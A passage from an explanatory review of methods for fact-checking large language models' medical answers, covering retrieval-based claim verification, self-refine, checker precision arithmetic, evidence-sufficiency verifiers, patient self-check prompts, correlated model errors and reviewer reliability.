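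The system retrieves seven passages from clinical guidelines, and GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) uses them to write an answer. GPT-4o then splits the answer into facts, typically about seven. For each fact, the system retrieves seven new passages, and GPT-4o labels the fact true or false. It rewrites the false ones and checks them again, up to three times, before it revises the full answer. The patient's details in the question also count as evidence, because otherwise the system might reject a correct statement about the patient's age that no guideline mentions.

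Searching again for each fact worked better than reusing the passages from the first search. These are the results when people with medical training checked GPT-4o's verdicts and compared the answers before and after:

| Questions | False facts detected | Flagged facts that were false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, also used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
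| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital tumour board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 8% | 3% |

Outside the tuning set, the system missed about half of the false facts. Most answers to the neurology questions and the second set of cancer questions did not change, because GPT-4o found nothing to correct. Answers to the tumour-board cases, which were harder, improved the most, but a single supervised reviewer judged them, whereas four doctors independently judged the answers to the second set of cancer questions.

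The paper's abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which MedGemma 27B achieved on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions and 25% in the tumour-board cases. Only about 1% of its facts were hallucinations in either set, so its detection rates are based on only a few errors.

Vladika and colleagues also compared fact-checking with a simpler method called self-refine, in which the model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it. They used AMEGA, a benchmark that scores answers against 1,337 criteria drawn from medical guidelines. Here are the scores for five of the eight models in this comparison:

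| Model | Initial answer | After fact-checking | After self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.3 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Fact-checking was significantly better for MedGemma and Llama, and self-refine was significantly better for GPT-4o. The other differences were not significant. GPT-4o's result may be partly due to AMEGA's scoring, which is based on whether answers include the right points. In self-refine, the model criticises its whole draft and can notice a missing point, while fact-checking only corrects what is already there. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own.

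Fact-checking used about ten times as many tokens as writing the initial answer, but it can link each fact to a guideline passage, which self-refine doesn't do. GPT-4o's first choice of passage was right 75% of the time.

Smaller claims may be easier to verify than whole sentences. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that a checker that split biomedical statements into small facts and searched the web had an F1 of 66.7%, compared with 60.7% for one that judged whole sentences without searching the web. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the search.

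### What an imperfect checker removes

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, of which 10 are false. A checker catches 8 of the false claims but also flags 9 of the 90 true ones:

share of flags that are right = 8 / (8 + 9) = 47%

The checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, but fewer than half of its flags are right because there are nine times as many true claims as false ones.

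Deleting all 17 flagged claims leaves 83, of which 2 are false:

error rate after deletion = 2 / 83 = 2.4%

Checking reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.4% but also removes nine true claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which true claims are lost. If one of them was a warning about bleeding, the shorter answer could be more dangerous than the original.

The same checker gives very different results when the model makes more or fewer errors:

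| False claims per 100 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | Error rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 7 | 77% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the checker removes about six true claims for every false one. A checker that helps a weak model may therefore do more harm than good for a strong one, unless it also gets better at recognising true claims.

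Developers can adjust how readily a checker flags facts. When Vladika and colleagues went from no worked examples in their prompts to four, the share of false facts detected rose from 44% to 78%, but the share of flagged facts that were actually false fell from 95% to 61%. They chose the more sensitive version because the model could dismiss a false alarm when it rewrote the fact.

Rewriting flagged claims instead of deleting them keeps more information, but it can introduce errors. When GPT-4o rewrote wrongly flagged facts, it made none of them false on the tuning questions but 17% of them false in the tumour-board cases. Llama 3 70B made half of its wrongly flagged facts false. In the example above, if rewriting corrected all 8 flagged false claims but made half of the 9 flagged true ones false, an average of 6.5 claims in 100 would be false, compared with 10 in 100 before checking and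 2.4 in 100 after deletion.

A checker with many false alarms can still save work by leaving people far fewer statements to check. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, used a small model to compare 57,000 statements in clinical guidelines with the articles they cited. It flagged about 2,700 statements as partly or strongly contradicted by their source. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. One of the confirmed statements said that exercise before knee surgery had a benefit that the cited trial had not found.

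### Checking the evidence before answering

A system can also check its evidence before it writes an answer. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a verifier model judges whether the retrieved documents are sufficient to answer the question. The evidence filtering in the Yale study instead judged passages one at a time. Several passages can each be relevant and still leave out something the answer needs.

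If the evidence is sufficient, the verifier writes its reasoning with citations, and a second model uses this to answer. If not, the verifier describes what is missing, and the system adds that description to the query and searches again. After three unsuccessful rounds, the second model answers from memory. The system doesn't abstain when it finds too little evidence, so users would need to know which answers had no support.

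Ning and colleagues tested the system on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Average accuracy was 64.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and 72.6% with Qwen3 8B, 2.7 and 2.4 points higher than the best other retrieval method they tried. Removing the repeated searches lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model and question set.

The verifier was often too strict. On MedMCQA, it rejected sufficient evidence 63% of the time before training on examples of good and bad judgments, and still did so 49% of the time afterwards. These mistakes cause extra searches and can make the system fall back on answering from memory when it has already retrieved enough evidence.

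### Fact-checking prompts for patients

Patients usually can't build a system like these, but they can ask a chatbot to check its own answer. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn tried this in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (2026), with an invented patient, a 23-year-old woman who takes "acne capsules" and thinks she may be pregnant. They used GPT-4o in September 2024 and OpenBioLLM-70B, an openly available medical model, in January 2025.

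The patient first asked each model what other information it needed. GPT-4o requested details of the acne medication, but OpenBioLLM did not. Those details mattered because the medication was isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The patient added the drug's name and asked her question again. Both models then checked GPT-4o's answer, using one prompt to check whether it was true and another to check whether it contradicted itself.

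Both models rated as true every claim they identified, and their reported agreement with three pharmacists was 86%. This agreement is weak evidence that the models can find errors. The pharmacists identified 16 claims and rated 13 as true and three as mostly true, so a checker that rated every claim true would have agreed with them on 81%.

The most serious problem was that GPT-4o contradicted itself about when to stop isotretinoin. Early in its answer, it advised stopping after a positive pregnancy test, but at the end it advised stopping immediately, which the pharmacists considered correct. When given the consistency prompt, GPT-4o did not identify the contradiction and instead suggested additions such as mental health support.

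In a separate test with ten true and ten false statements, mostly about medicines, GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM agreed on 19. These were short statements such as "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness", which are easier to judge than advice spread over several paragraphs.

### Errors that the writer and checker share

When a model checks its own answer from memory, it may approve an error for the same reason it made the error. For example, if its training text led it to associate a gene with the wrong disease, asking it again doesn't give it any new information.

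Using another company's model to check claims is of limited help, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When models judged other models' answers, they tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

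Checking a claim against outside evidence can help, but only if the search finds the right evidence. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) had models decide whether evidence supported, contradicted or did not address 1,752 health claims. The F1 score, averaged across the three verdicts and three language models, was 0.33 with the claim alone, 0.34 with abstracts retrieved from PubMed and 0.65 with the evidence that experts had linked to the claim. When a claim had a known PubMed source, the search returned that source in its top ten results only 22% of the time.

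Experts compile curated databases separately from the model, so these databases are less likely to repeat its mistakes. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, give the example of a claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction, and a model that compared the claim with those passages gave it a 93% chance of being supported. The claim scored only 5% against a database that linked drugs to diseases, and the combined score was low enough to reject it.

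But a database can also make a checker reject true claims. Ji and colleagues tried one database that covered 63% of the pairs of terms in their claims and another that covered 94%. For answers by the medical model Meditron3, the share of claims marked as contradicted rose from 15% to 27% with the smaller database. They attribute the rise to the checker treating gaps in the database as contradictions. They therefore let the database change a verdict only when the text strongly supported a claim and the database strongly opposed it. With this rule and the larger database, the share fell to 13.5%.

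Even with a good database, a model usually has to choose what to look up and then interpret the result. In GeneAgent, GPT-4 does both, so it can still misread a record in a way that supports its own draft.

Human reviewers can catch such misreadings, but they make mistakes too. Jin and colleagues report that when three annotators with biomedical training judged how strongly 100 articles supported or contradicted a claim, each annotator's initial judgment matched the group's later consensus for only 54 to 69 articles. Reviewers may also trust a model too readily. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects.

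In the worked example, a reviewer who checked only the 17 flagged claims and judged them all correctly would restore the nine true ones but miss the two false claims that the checker had passed. Someone would have to check the other 83 claims to find those, or at least the ones that could cause harm if wrong.
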